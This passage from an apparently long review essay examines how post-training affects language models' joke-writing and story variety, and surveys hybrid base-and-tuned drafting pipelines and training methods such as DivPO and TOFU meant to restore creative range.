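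A general language model used as a judge gave similar results. It rated 81 percent of strongly stereotyped jokes as hilarious, compared with 69 percent of jokes without a stereotype. It gave the same rating to 90.5 percent of mildly toxic jokes and 83 percent of severely toxic ones, which fits the idea that a violation is funniest when it seems benign. But the overall correlations with humor were small (0.10 for stereotypes and 0.21 for toxicity), and the model rated most jokes as hilarious, so its ratings don't separate funny jokes from unfunny ones very well.

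Human ratings should help separate a real trade-off from the judges' bias. Dogra and colleagues used ratings from an earlier study in which people marked satirical headlines written by three models as funny or not. The table shows the share of funny and unfunny headlines that a language model then labeled stereotyped or toxic.

| | Stereotyped, funny | Stereotyped, not funny | Toxic, funny | Toxic, not funny |
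|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 20.5% | 15.8% | 86.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 9.1% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Mistral | 23.5% | 15.4% | 79.4% | 76.9% |

For all three models, the funny headlines were more often stereotyped than the unfunny ones, but the samples were small, at only 82, 94 and 99 headlines judging by the percentages. Across the three models, 21 percent of funny headlines (25 of 117) contained stereotypes, compared with 13 percent of unfunny ones (21 of 158). If stereotypes made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 8 percent of the time. For toxicity, the combined shares are almost the same, at 85 and 84 percent.

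The toxicity labels are also doubtful. The same language model marked about 82 percent of the original serious headlines as toxic, so its label probably covers grim news as well as cruelty. The human ratings give some support for a link between funniness and stereotypes, but none for a link between funniness and toxicity.

Even a real link wouldn't mean that a safer model has to be less funny. The 10,000 openings came from jokes with stereotyped punchlines, so a harmless ending had to work against the setup. A comedian who wanted to avoid the stereotype would probably write a different setup. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, provide a better basis for a test. They had 20 people rate each of 10,000 short texts for both humor and offense. Predicting which jokes would divide the raters proved harder for systems than detecting humor. Collecting the same kinds of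 ratings for jokes by a cautious and a less cautious version of one model would show how much humor is lost through caution, and for which raters.

Post-training had also done little to stop these models from using stereotypes. More than half of their punchlines contained one, according to both the classifier and the language-model judge. Asking OLMo-2 13B not to be offensive reduced the share only from 61 to 52 percent. Dogra and colleagues had expected safety training to make stereotyped punchlines less probable, but these were slightly more predictable than other punchlines in the three OLMo-2 models and slightly less predictable in the other three models.

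### Choosing the funniest card

Cards Against Humanity is a party game in which players fill a blank in a sentence with the funniest card in their hand. Many of the cards are crude or offensive. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) used records of 4,947 rounds from an online version in which one player chose from ten cards. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and GPT-5.2) were given the same choices twice, with the cards in a different order each time. The prompt told the models that profanity and political incorrectness were fine.

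The models picked the player's card between 13 and 18 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. Always picking the card most popular with other players would have matched the player's choice 19 percent of the time. The models agreed with one another much more often, in 21 to 45 percent of rounds depending on the pair. Part of this agreement came from shared preferences for certain topics.

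The 18 percent match rate is hard to judge on its own because each round records only one person's choice, and nobody knows how often a second player would have agreed. The popularity figure is a better comparison. A card's general popularity predicted an individual's choice better than the models did, even without taking into account the sentence the card had to complete.

Prudishness alone doesn't explain the topics the models chose. Cards about the body made up 31 to 40 percent of the choices of every model except GPT-5.2, compared with 21 percent of people's. The same four models also picked sexual cards more often than people did, while GPT-5.2 picked them less often, at 15 percent compared with people's 24. All five models chose cards about identity, such as race, gender or disability, less often than people did, at 3 to 5 percent compared with 10. They also chose fewer cards about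 politics and society, at 6 to 8 percent compared with people's 14.

Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may conflict with the game's transgressive humor. The models' avoidance of identity topics fits that explanation and resembles the comedians' complaint about monologues. But the researchers didn't test base models, and models may also avoid politics because they are trained to please people with different opinions. Refusals had little effect on the results. Gemini failed to choose a card in 280 rounds, probably because of a content filter, but the other models almost always picked one.

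### Variety, funniness and permitted targets

A model could tell less varied jokes without becoming less funny to any one listener, who may hear only one. It could also be very funny while avoiding jokes about some groups. There is strong evidence that ChatGPT repeated its jokes in early 2023, and recent models can write jokes that people enjoy. Reluctance to joke about identity is the change most plausibly due to safety training. All three findings lack a comparison between a base model's jokes and those of its own tuned version. West and Potts, for example, compared base and tuned models on poems.

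Base models could attempt most of these tasks. Dogra and colleagues' joke openings would work without instructions, because finishing a joke is ordinary text continuation. OLMo-2 is available as a base model, after SFT and after DPO, so researchers could check whether stereotyped punchlines become rarer and at which stage. To measure variety, they could give a base model a page of jokes, have it write the next one a thousand times, and count the repeats. The base model might also repeat the tomato joke often. For Cards Against Humanity, they could compare the probabilities a base model assigns to the ten cards.

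People would have to judge whether each model's jokes were funny, both its typical ones and its best.

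## Can a base model and a tuned model draft together, and how is that tested?

A base model's stories vary more than a tuned model's, but many are unusable. A hybrid drafting pipeline uses both models on the same text to try to combine the base model's range with the tuned model's reliability. The tuned model can edit the base model's draft, or a program can mix the two models' probabilities for the next word, blend their weights, or switch between them during drafting.

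### Drafting with one model and editing with the other

*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest arrangement. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B wrote drafts from a prompt containing three examples. The tuned version then rewrote each draft separately, with instructions to keep its concept and improve qualities such as realism and correctness. In one case, the base model wrote a school math problem with a wrong answer, and the tuned model clarified the question and corrected the reasoning.

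The researchers wanted varied training data, such as math problems and emails, and did not test fiction. The average cosine similarity between math problems was 0.313 for the base model and 0.421 for the tuned model. Editing barely changed the spread of similarities, so it preserved the base model's variety. The researchers then trained a small model on problems from each source and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

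| Drafted by | Edited by | Trained model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 21.8% |
| Tuned model | – | 17.8% |
| Base model | – | 22.4% |
| Tuned model | Tuned model | 25.4% |
| Base model | Tuned model | 29.8% |

The full pipeline beat the tuned model's unedited problems by 12 points. Giving the tuned model's own drafts a second pass, which requires no base model, accounted for 7.6 of those points, and using a base model for the drafts added the other 4.4. Without the fourth row, readers would have credited the base model with the whole improvement.

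Editing may damage fiction more than math problems, because a story's voice lies in the wording that an editor replaces, while a math problem keeps most of its value if its concept survives. A tuned editor could give ten different plots the same muted tone, and embeddings that mostly reflect topic would barely show the change. There appears to be no published test of this pipeline on stories. Researchers could run one by applying Li and colleagues' measures of theme, emotion and style to each draft before and after editing.

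### Mixing the probabilities

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combine the models at every token. Their method, conformative decoding, first discards the tuned model's least likely tokens, keeping the smallest set that covers 95 percent of its probability. It then gives each remaining token w the score

score(w) = γ log p_tuned(w) + (1 − γ) log p_base(w)

and converts the scores back into probabilities. The researchers set γ to 0.5, which amounts to multiplying the two models' probabilities, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented example for the next word of a story:

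| Next word | Tuned model | Base model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| harbor | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| bakery | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 |

The mixture makes "harbor" four times as likely as the tuned model does. "Bakery" can't appear, however much the base model favors it, because the first two words cover 96 percent of the tuned model's probability. Excluding words this way protects the text from nonsense but limits how much variety the base model can restore.

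Peeperkorn and colleagues measured what tuning had removed, using 53 prompts from r/WritingPrompts that each had at least 50 stories by people. The base and tuned versions of five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each wrote 50 stories per prompt. Each story began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. Without these openings, the base models often failed to write a story. For all five models, the tuned version's stories varied less than the base version's in both wording and meaning. In the two OLMo models studied stage by stage, DPO reduced variety the most and RLVR reduced it little. Li and colleagues found much the same for Olmo 3.

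Conformative decoding increased the variety of stories written for the same prompt in four of the five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the variety of wording fell. The researchers call the gains "significant but modest", and suggest that Llama benefited least because tuning had narrowed it least. They also report that quality held up, as measured by the share of generated stories whose embeddings fall among those of human stories. This measures resemblance to Reddit fiction, and no readers judged whether the stories were good.

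### Putting base-model layers back

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Post-training changes the weights but not the structure, so researchers can copy some of the base model's layers back into the tuned model. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restore a single run of consecutive layers to their base weights.

Testing every run of layers on stories would take too long, so the researchers chose the layers with a much simpler task. They prompted each candidate model for a random digit or letter within stated limits, such as a whole number from 0 to 5. They measured quality as the total probability of permitted answers, and diversity as the entropy among those answers. They then picked the run with the most diversity that kept at least 90 percent of the tuned model's quality. In Llama 3.1 8B, this meant restoring layers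 12 to 17.

Across jokes, poems and stories by three models, restoring layers raised diversity, measured as mean pairwise distance, by an average of 42.5 percent and lowered a language-model judge's quality scores by 2.1 percent. Averaging all the weights of the base and tuned models did worse, raising diversity by 27.3 percent and lowering quality by 6.0 percent. For stories alone, restoring layers increased diversity by 34 percent in Llama and 24 percent in Gemma. The third model, Qwen, is harder to assess because the paper prints identical diversity figures for its poems and stories, which looks like a copying error.

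The printed examples suggest that subjects changed more than style. Given the prompt "Write a story", the tuned Llama model wrote three stories about a curious and adventurous girl called Luna. The restored model wrote about a mysterious stranger, a sea captain and a girl called Emily. But Emily's village is "nestled in the rolling hills", like Luna's, and the stranger's town is Willow Creek, also the setting of a Luna story. Asked for a joke, the tuned model told the same one about Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat three times. The restored model told that joke too, along with one about a fake noodle and a familiar one about atoms.

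The choice of layers seems to matter. On factual questions with many right answers, restoring the same number of layers at the start of the stack changed almost nothing, and restoring them at the end led to more wrong answers. The Qwen result needs checking. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered from 0, so the run chosen for it (12 to 27) is its last 16 layers. Yet the paper reports 98 percent correct answers for the chosen run and 70 percent for the last layers, so at least one of those descriptions must be wrong.

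A restored model takes no more compute to run than the original. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) also changes the weights, but it starts by training the base model further on creative writing. It then adds a chosen fraction of the difference between the original base and tuned weights, so that the model can follow instructions.

### Choosing a model for each word

*Nudging* (2024) describes a system in which a base model writes and a tuned model takes over wherever the base model is uncertain. Wang and colleagues do the opposite in BACo (Base-Aligned Collaboration). The base model writes where it is uncertain, since many continuations are plausible there. The two models mostly choose the same words where the text is predictable, so leaving those words to the tuned model reduces variety only slightly.

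A short rule, which Wang and colleagues call a router, chooses between the models after each complete word. Their best router works as follows:

1. If the tuned model's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the tuned model writes it.
2. Otherwise, if the base model gives no token a probability as high as the threshold γ, the base model writes the next word.
3. In all other cases, the tuned model writes it.

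The tuned model also writes the first token every time, and the text can end only when the tuned model's most likely next token is the end marker. The table applies these rules to an invented sentence, "Marta hid the radio in the flour", with γ set to 0.3.

| Next word | Base model's highest probability | Tuned model's most likely token | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | – | – | Tuned (first token) |
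| hid | 0.08 | a word | Base |
| the | 0.55 | a word | Tuned |
| radio | 0.04 | a word | Base |
| in | 0.45 | a word | Tuned |
| the | 0.62 | a word | Tuned |
| flour | 0.12 | a word | Base |
| (period) | 0.25 | a period | Tuned |

The base model writes the three words that make this opening specific. At the end, the base model's highest probability is again below the threshold, but the punctuation rule takes precedence. If γ had been 0.1, the tuned model would have written the word after "in the" and might have chosen "drawer".

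The paper's appendix describes this router differently, with the base model writing whenever its next token isn't punctuation. The threshold would then have almost no effect, so Wang and colleagues probably ran the version in the main text.

A higher threshold doesn't guarantee a livelier story. In one example, which used a simpler router without the punctuation rule, the prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The tuned model alone wrote about Lily, her golden retriever Max and a clearing full of wildflowers. With γ at 0.6, the two models together wrote only that Mary walked her dog Spot and saw a boy playing with a ball. The base model alone wrote much the same story.

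### Scoring the whole trade-off

Wang and colleagues first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B by taking ten answers from each to open-ended WildChat prompts. Of the base model's ten answers, an average of 8.13 were distinct, compared with 2.58 for the tuned model. Average scores from a reward model were 1.28 for the base model's answers and 7.62 for the tuned model's.

A useful hybrid should reach combinations of quality and diversity that neither model reaches alone. Changing the threshold in BACo, or the temperature in a single model, trades one for the other. Running each method at several settings gives a series of points on a graph of diversity against quality. The researchers rescale the graph so that quality runs from 0 (the base model at its usual temperature) to 1 (the tuned model at its usual temperature). For measures where higher means more varied, diversity runs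 from 0 (the tuned model) to 1 (the theoretical maximum).

Coverage is the area under a method's curve on this graph. Dominance is the method's share of the frontier, which consists of the points that no other point beats on both quality and diversity. Suppose two methods each have three settings:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Coverage | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A (quality, diversity) | 0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.6 | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 57% |
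| Method B (quality, diversity) | 0, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 1, 0.1 | 0.28 | 41% |

For A, the area is 0.5 × 0.7 for the first half of the quality range plus 0.5 × 0.3 for the second, or 0.50. The frontier consists of A's first two points and B's last two. Dividing the frontier halfway between neighboring points gives A 65 percent of the frontier's quality range and 50 percent of its diversity range. Dominance is the harmonic mean of these two shares. B has little more than half of A's Coverage but a respectable Dominance, because it does well at the high-quality end and its poor first setting doesn't lower its Dominance.

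Wang and colleagues calculated Coverage and Dominance for every pairing of eleven diversity measures with two quality measures, then averaged each score across the pairings. The results below are for Llama 3 8B, with Coverage listed first.

| | Short requests (NoveltyBench) | Chat (WildChat) | Stories (Narrative-Discourse) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.142, 11.4% | 0.000, 4.4% | 0.152, 27.2% | 0.098, 14.3% |
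| Tuned model | 0.200, 28.6% | 0.165, 44.1% | 0.194, 44.4% | 0.186, 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.176, 7.2% | 0.408, 13.5% | 0.199, 8.1% | 0.261, 9.6% |
| BACo | 0.474, 39.9% | 0.463, 38.0% | 0.271, 20.3% | 0.403, 32.7% |

BACo has an average Coverage of 0.403, well ahead of its best rival, Nudging, at 0.261. The tuned model has higher Dominance overall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to high temperatures, at which the tuned model produces long, poor texts that score well on variety of wording. On measures of meaning, BACo leads in Dominance by 40.5 to 29.2 percent.

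Stories are BACo's weakest area. The story test had models continue film synopses from the first turning point to the end. BACo's lead in Coverage came entirely from wording, and on measures of meaning Nudging scored higher (0.194 against 0.174). The tuned model also had more Dominance on meaning than BACo (41.2 percent against 24.2), a gap that high-temperature wording can't explain. BACo did better on the shape of the plot. At comparable quality, its stories varied more than the tuned model's in where their turning points fell and in their arousal curves.

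But "comparable quality" here means similar perplexity under the tuned model, so a story counts as better the more predictable it is to that model. Sui showed that professional writers' sentences are less predictable to models than the models' own sentences, so this measure would probably underrate good fiction. The other quality measure is a general-purpose reward model, which has the same weaknesses as the one in NoveltyBench.

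Most of the tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and even at that size BACo didn't always lead. With OLMo 2 on NoveltyBench, Nudging scored higher on Coverage (0.281 against 0.236), though BACo scored much higher on Dominance. In one test with Llama 3.1 70B on open-ended chat questions, the researchers compared BACo with the tuned model at a similar reward score. About 15 percent of BACo's answers had a similarity below 0.6, which the researchers considered genuinely diverse, compared with 5 or 8 percent of the tuned model's answers, depending on the sampling method.

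### How much of the gain comes from the rule

To find out whether the router mattered, Wang and colleagues tried switching between the two models at random. On NoveltyBench, the tuned model alone had a Coverage of 0.200, random switching 0.451 and the best router 0.474. Random switching therefore achieved more than 90 percent of the best router's improvement over the tuned model.

The researchers argue that random switching mostly adds superficial variety, and its Dominance scores support this. Random switching scored 17.0 percent on measures of meaning, against 31.3 percent for the best router, and zero on semantic entropy. But its Coverage on meaning was 0.409, higher than the threshold rule used alone (0.397). The best router does better than random switching, but most of the benefit comes from having a base model write some of the words. A more elaborate router, which used another language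 model to judge whether the text had room to diverge, did much worse than random switching (0.278).

Another control replaced the base model with a second tuned model from the Llama family. Coverage fell to 0.014, below that of a single tuned model, which suggests that alternating between models isn't enough to raise Coverage. The size of the drop is less certain, because Coverage discards any setting that exceeds the original tuned model's quality, so a pair of tuned models could score lower for writing better answers.

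Wang and colleagues also found that the base model contributes most at the start of a text and less as it continues. In a story, it would therefore influence the characters and setting more than the ending. If readers mainly complain that every conflict ends in reconciliation, dividing the work this way may do little to fix that.

### What the readers compared

Human annotators gave BACo's answers an average quality rating of 4.04 out of 5 on NoveltyBench, compared with 2.83 for the tuned model's. On WildChat, the ratings were 3.83 and 3.44. The annotators also judged BACo's answers more diverse in 79.0 percent of comparisons on NoveltyBench and 63.9 percent on WildChat. They picked one of its answers as the most creative 79.6 percent of the time on NoveltyBench and 61.8 percent on WildChat.

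In this small study, four computing students rated three answers per method to 20 prompts from each dataset except the story dataset, whose texts were too long to compare in groups. The students agreed well on quality but only modestly on diversity (a kappa of 0.268), with somewhat better agreement on creativity (0.485).

A more serious problem is how they matched the two systems. They adjusted each system's settings until the reward model gave both similar scores, 5.93 for the tuned model and 5.85 for BACo. In the published example, this meant running the tuned model at a temperature of 1.45 instead of the 1.0 used in most of the other tests. The prompt was from a 74-year-old woman on Corfu who wanted an email inviting her boyfriend to visit. Two of the tuned model's three emails start well but turn into gibberish, and received ratings of 2.8 and 3.5. The third stays coherent and received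 4.5, higher than two of BACo's three.

The ratings therefore show that BACo adds variety better than raising the temperature does. They don't show that people prefer its answers to those of a tuned model at an ordinary temperature. They also give reason to doubt the reward model, which scored the two systems as equal when readers rated them more than a point apart.

The diversity result also partly reflects quality, because annotators were told that if one group of answers contained too much gibberish to judge, they should choose the other as more diverse. This rule sensibly keeps nonsense from winning, but some of BACo's wins may be due to the tuned model producing gibberish.

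BACo can end a text too early. This may happen when one model begins a text that the other would not have begun, making the end marker the most likely next token. One joke in a set of ten reads, in full, "Here's one for ya." Wang and colleagues note that a program can detect such short outputs and start again with little overhead. A story that ends abruptly after 400 words would be harder to detect.

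### Switching by the passage, and what happens to safety

Changing models at every word could interrupt a train of thought. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead switch every 50 tokens among Llama 3.1 8B and two Tulu 3 models built on it. Another small model chooses which of the three writes next. To train it, the researchers had each of the three write the next passage of an unfinished answer, generated many random continuations from each passage, and recorded which model led to the best average result. The final tuned model always writes the opening and closing passages.

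They compared this system with several others on 18 tasks. The table shows results on three of the tasks for the separate models and two simpler hybrids. CoCoNot tests whether a model declines requests it should decline.

| | Poems | Variety of movie reviews | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.6 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| After SFT | 49.5 | 3.8 | 64.0 |
| Final tuned model | 77.7 | 0.9 | 53.1 |
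| Mixed probabilities | 53.8 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| Averaged weights | 78.0 | 13.9 | 66.0 |

Switching models by the passage raised the variety of movie reviews to 14.1 but scored only 70.9 on poems, below the final tuned model. The base model's poem score was far behind, yet West and Potts's readers found a base model's poems the most original. The score therefore probably measures something other than originality, such as following the request.

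Mixing the probabilities restored most of the base model's variety and most of its willingness to comply with unsuitable requests. Some of the drop on CoCoNot, which tests whether a model declines such requests, may reflect a general loss of ability, since mixing also halved the score for following ordinary instructions. Averaging the weights seems to avoid the problem, but its three scores may come from different blends. The averaging method, a greedy soup, keeps only models that improve the result, and each of its scores is close to that of the best single model on the same measure.

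Wang and colleagues' main results include no test on harmful requests. They say more diversity could amplify harmful output without safeguards, and they recommend using BACo with content filters. Having the tuned model write the first token offers little protection by itself, because the base model can take over from the next word.

### Designing a fair test

The most informative test would remove each part of a pipeline in turn, as Zhu and colleagues did. For a pipeline in which a base model drafts and a tuned model edits, that would require at least these versions:

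| Version | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| Base draft, tuned edit | The full pipeline |
| Base draft, no edit | What editing adds and removes |
| Tuned draft, tuned edit | The benefit of a second pass |
| Tuned draft, no edit, usual temperature | What users get now |
| Tuned drafts made in the same computing time | Whether the extra time would be better spent on more drafts |

For a system that switches between models, random switching with the same share of words from the base model should replace the editing controls.

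The versions' texts have to be comparable in quality, and the emails from Corfu show that a reward model can't reliably match it. Readers could rate a trial batch from each version at several settings, and the researchers could choose settings with similar ratings. Alternatively, they could set a minimum standard and count variety only among the texts that meet it. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a Vendi Score of this kind with 128 answers per prompt. When one rival method produced mostly nonsense in creative writing, its score fell to almost zero.

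The readers should include people who edit or teach fiction, and no reader should know which system wrote which story. Expert and general readers can have opposite preferences, so their results should be reported separately. Ratings of individual stories would measure quality, but judging diversity requires participants to read several stories per prompt, which both Peeperkorn and colleagues and Wang and colleagues considered too much reading. One way around this is to compare three stories at a time, as D K and Hatzel did. Separate questions about plot, voice and emotional tone would show which kind of range a pipeline had restored.

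Twenty prompts are too few to detect a modest advantage. If two systems were equally good, a given one would win at least 12 of 20 prompts about a quarter of the time, but at least 60 of 100 only about 3 percent of the time. Extra readers make each verdict more reliable but can't make up for a narrow choice of prompts.

Safety checks should apply to the finished text, because one model may start to refuse a request and the other may then comply. The test prompts should include plainly dangerous requests, the same requests placed inside a story, and dark fiction that breaks no rule. A pipeline that can write a convincing murderer has recovered something valuable, but it has also lost a protection the developer intended if the murderer gives working instructions for a poison.

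The comparison should also include computing time and memory. BACo took 22.9 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 9.8 for the tuned model, and used nearly twice the memory. In the time BACo needs for ten stories, the tuned model could write about 23, from which a person might pick ten that differ. The researchers hadn't optimized BACo for speed, so it could become faster. Feng and colleagues trained their tuned model on the output of their switching system and kept 57.5 percent of the gains with a quarter of the computing that the system needs to run. *CreativeInstruct* likewise trains a single model on text from BACo.

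None of these hybrids can show whether safety training caused the narrowing, because a base model lacks all post-training, not just safety training. A more direct test would replace the base model with a model post-trained without the safety examples and measure how much range that restored.

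## Can different training or prompting restore the range?

Narrow writing is a fault of current training methods if a single model can write stories that are both varied and good, but it may be unavoidable in assistants if no model can. Hybrid pipelines can't show which is true, because they rely on a base model for variety. Attempts to change one model's training, or only its prompts, provide better evidence.

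### Picking unusual winners

Ordinary DPO often takes a model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt as the winner and its lowest-scoring answer as the loser. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), keep the training method and change how they choose the pairs:

1. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers close to the top score form a pool of possible winners, and answers close to the bottom score form a pool of possible losers. A setting called ρ fixes how close they must be, as a percentage of the distance between the highest and lowest scores.
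3. The most unusual answer in the top pool becomes the winner, and the most ordinary answer in the bottom pool becomes the loser.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare among the answers, or if another language model labels it as unusual.

Suppose a model writes two lighthouse stories that score 10 and 9.6, a divorce story that scores 9, a clumsy lighthouse story that scores 3 and a muddled ghost story that scores 2. DPO would train the model to prefer the best lighthouse story to the ghost story. With ρ at 25 percent, the top pool contains the stories that score 8 or more, and the bottom pool contains those that score 4 or less. DivPO would therefore train the model to prefer the divorce story to the clumsy lighthouse story.

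DivPO's best-known result is a 74.6 percent increase in "story diversity" over DPO, with a 6.4 percent drop in quality. The task was only to list five words that could be used in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model's 16 lists contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times, while DivPO's lists contained 58 different words.

The researchers then had the original Llama 3.1 8B, a tuned model, write a one-paragraph story from each of the models' lists, and the gains were much smaller.

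| Source of the five words | Different words in the stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 921 | 0.1528 |

At a ρ of 30, the stories used 15 percent more distinct words than with DPO, but only 6 percent more than with the original Llama. No setting beat the original on both measures in this table. DivPO prevents much of the narrowing that DPO adds, but these results don't show that it restores what earlier post-training removed. They also don't test the DivPO model's prose, because it wrote none of the stories itself.

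Training for variety could also teach a model to write less. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues, 2025) applied DivPO's selection to very short stories and found that the preferred stories averaged 50 words fewer than the rejected ones. Both the diversity measure and the reward model favored short texts. The paper instead paired stories whose lengths differed by no more than five words. Training on 3,000 such pairs still increased variety in wording and meaning, with small gains or losses in quality, so brevity doesn't explain the whole effect.

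### Giving unusual stories more weight

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs but make the model learn more from some of them. They use stories that people posted on r/WritingPrompts, with upvotes as the sign of quality. Each story gets a deviation δ, which is its average distance from the other stories written for the same prompt. The loss for a pair with winner w and loser l is

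loss = −δ_w log σ( β log [ π(w) / π₀(w) ] − β log [ π(l) / π₀(l) ] )

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the SFT model it started from. Without δ_w, this is the ordinary DPO loss, which falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser. If three stories are 0.2 apart from one another and a fourth is 0.8 from each of them, the three each have a deviation of 0.4 and the fourth has 0.8. A pair that the fourth story wins then counts twice as much as a pair that one of the other three wins.

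The best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, wrote stories that were about as varied as the human ones in the dataset, with quality scores similar to GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a trade-off of 23 percent more variety for a 5 percent fall in a quality score based on Reddit. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers. The modified Llama's stories included a dark fantasy about bear princes and a supernatural tale set underwater.

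This is strong evidence that alignment training doesn't have to narrow a model's range, because the comparison is with people and the method is a form of preference training. A human evaluation also supported the gain in diversity. The evidence on quality is weaker, since the score relies on Reddit votes, which reflect one community's taste. The researchers also trained only on creative writing, so the result doesn't establish that a general assistant could keep this range along with its other abilities. The method needs several good stories per prompt. Quality fell when there were too few, though a small change to the loss or better training stories fixed this.

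### Teaching one model when to loosen up

*CreativeInstruct* (August 2026) tries to give a single model the benefits of a hybrid. The researchers used BACo, which switches between a base and a tuned model, to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing prompts from Tulu 3's SFT data. They tagged the start and end of every stretch that the base model wrote or where the two models gave nearly equal probabilities, then fine-tuned the tuned model on the tagged text. After this training, the model inserts the tags itself and writes more freely between them, without the base model.

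The table compares each tuned model's stories before and after this training. A language-model judge scored relevance out of 5, and a reward model based on human preferences scored writing quality out of 10.

| | Vendi Score, before | Vendi Score, BACo | Vendi Score, after | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.91 | 3.50 | 4.75 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.68 | 3.20 | 4.17 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
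| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.36 | 2.57 | 3.36 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.26 | 2.97 | 3.93 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.52 | – | 3.29 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Variety rose in all five models, but relevance and coherence fell in all five. Writing quality rose in four models and dropped by more than a point in the fifth, which had started with the highest score. The researchers nevertheless say the gain in variety came without a loss of quality.

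Surprisingly, the trained models beat BACo, which generated their training text. This may be partly because BACo did badly here. With Llama, the average distance between its stories was 0.255, lower than the tuned model's 0.309, and stories were already BACo's weakest area in Wang and colleagues' tests. The tags account for only part of the gain. Training Llama on the same text without them produced more than half of the total improvement in Vendi Score, raising it to 3.98, though the tagged version scored higher on coherence and writing quality.

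Three students compared sets of five stories that Llama wrote before and after the training. They judged the later sets more creative in 70.3 percent of cases and more diverse in 57.4 percent. The training was meant to improve diversity, but the diversity result could be due to chance. The students disagreed so much about quality that the researchers dropped those ratings.

Other projects use training data to increase variety. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer have a tuned model rewrite a base model's answers. They then filter the results for safety and instruction-following, and use DPO to favor answers that add something new. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) draws on more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from psychological tests of creativity. When the *CreativeInstruct* researchers trained Llama with this method, its plots became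 much more varied, but its relevance score fell to 3.09.

### Changing supervised fine-tuning

Narrowing often begins before preference training, so some researchers change SFT. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) attributes the narrowing to the usual training loss, which causes the model to neglect rare patterns in the examples and forget some of what it learned as a base model. The paper's replacement loss, TOFU, includes a remedy for each problem.

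TOFU applies the loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to limit forgetting. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.75 and another 0.25. Squaring and rescaling these gives 0.9 and 0.1. If the training target is 90 percent confidence, the sharpened copy already meets it. The model writes stories with the original probabilities, so it still chooses the second word a quarter of the time.

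To protect rare patterns, TOFU multiplies each word's effect on the model by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

where p is the probability that the model already gives the word. With γ at 2, a word with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.03, and a word with a probability of 0.1 gets 1.22. The model therefore spends little effort on becoming surer of what it would have written anyway.

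The table shows short-story results for three models with no earlier post-training. Self-BLEU runs from 0 to 100 here, and lower scores mean more varied wording. A language model scored quality out of 5.

| Self-BLEU, quality | Base model | Ordinary SFT | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4, 3.9 | 22.5, 4.8 | 12.7, 4.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 12.3, 3.7 | 24.5, 4.8 | 11.9, 4.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3, 2.9 | 23.8, 3.7 | 10.8, 3.6 |

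TOFU kept nearly all of the base models' variety in wording and most of the improvement in quality. Another method cut Mistral's Self-BLEU to 3.7 (lower means more varied), but its quality score fell to 2.5, well below the base model's.

The researchers also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests on two benchmarks, Malicious Instruct and HarmBench. Qwen3 and Phi-4, which already had safeguards, complied no more often after TOFU than after ordinary SFT, so their more varied wording didn't come with fewer refusals. The other models complied so readily after any kind of SFT that TOFU could hardly have made them worse. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the SFT data contained many safety examples, or whether the variety would survive later preference training, which the researchers leave open.

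*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a method that starts even earlier, while the base model is being trained. It pairs documents with descriptions of their meaning so that the model learns how varied such descriptions are, then preserves that spread during post-training. For stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters lost only about 15 percent as much semantic diversity as it would have with standard SFT, and it did as well on ordinary benchmarks. Larger models lost more diversity with standard SFT, so the problem may not go away as models grow. However, a developer can't apply the method to a finished base model without training it further on annotated text.

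### Training on good books

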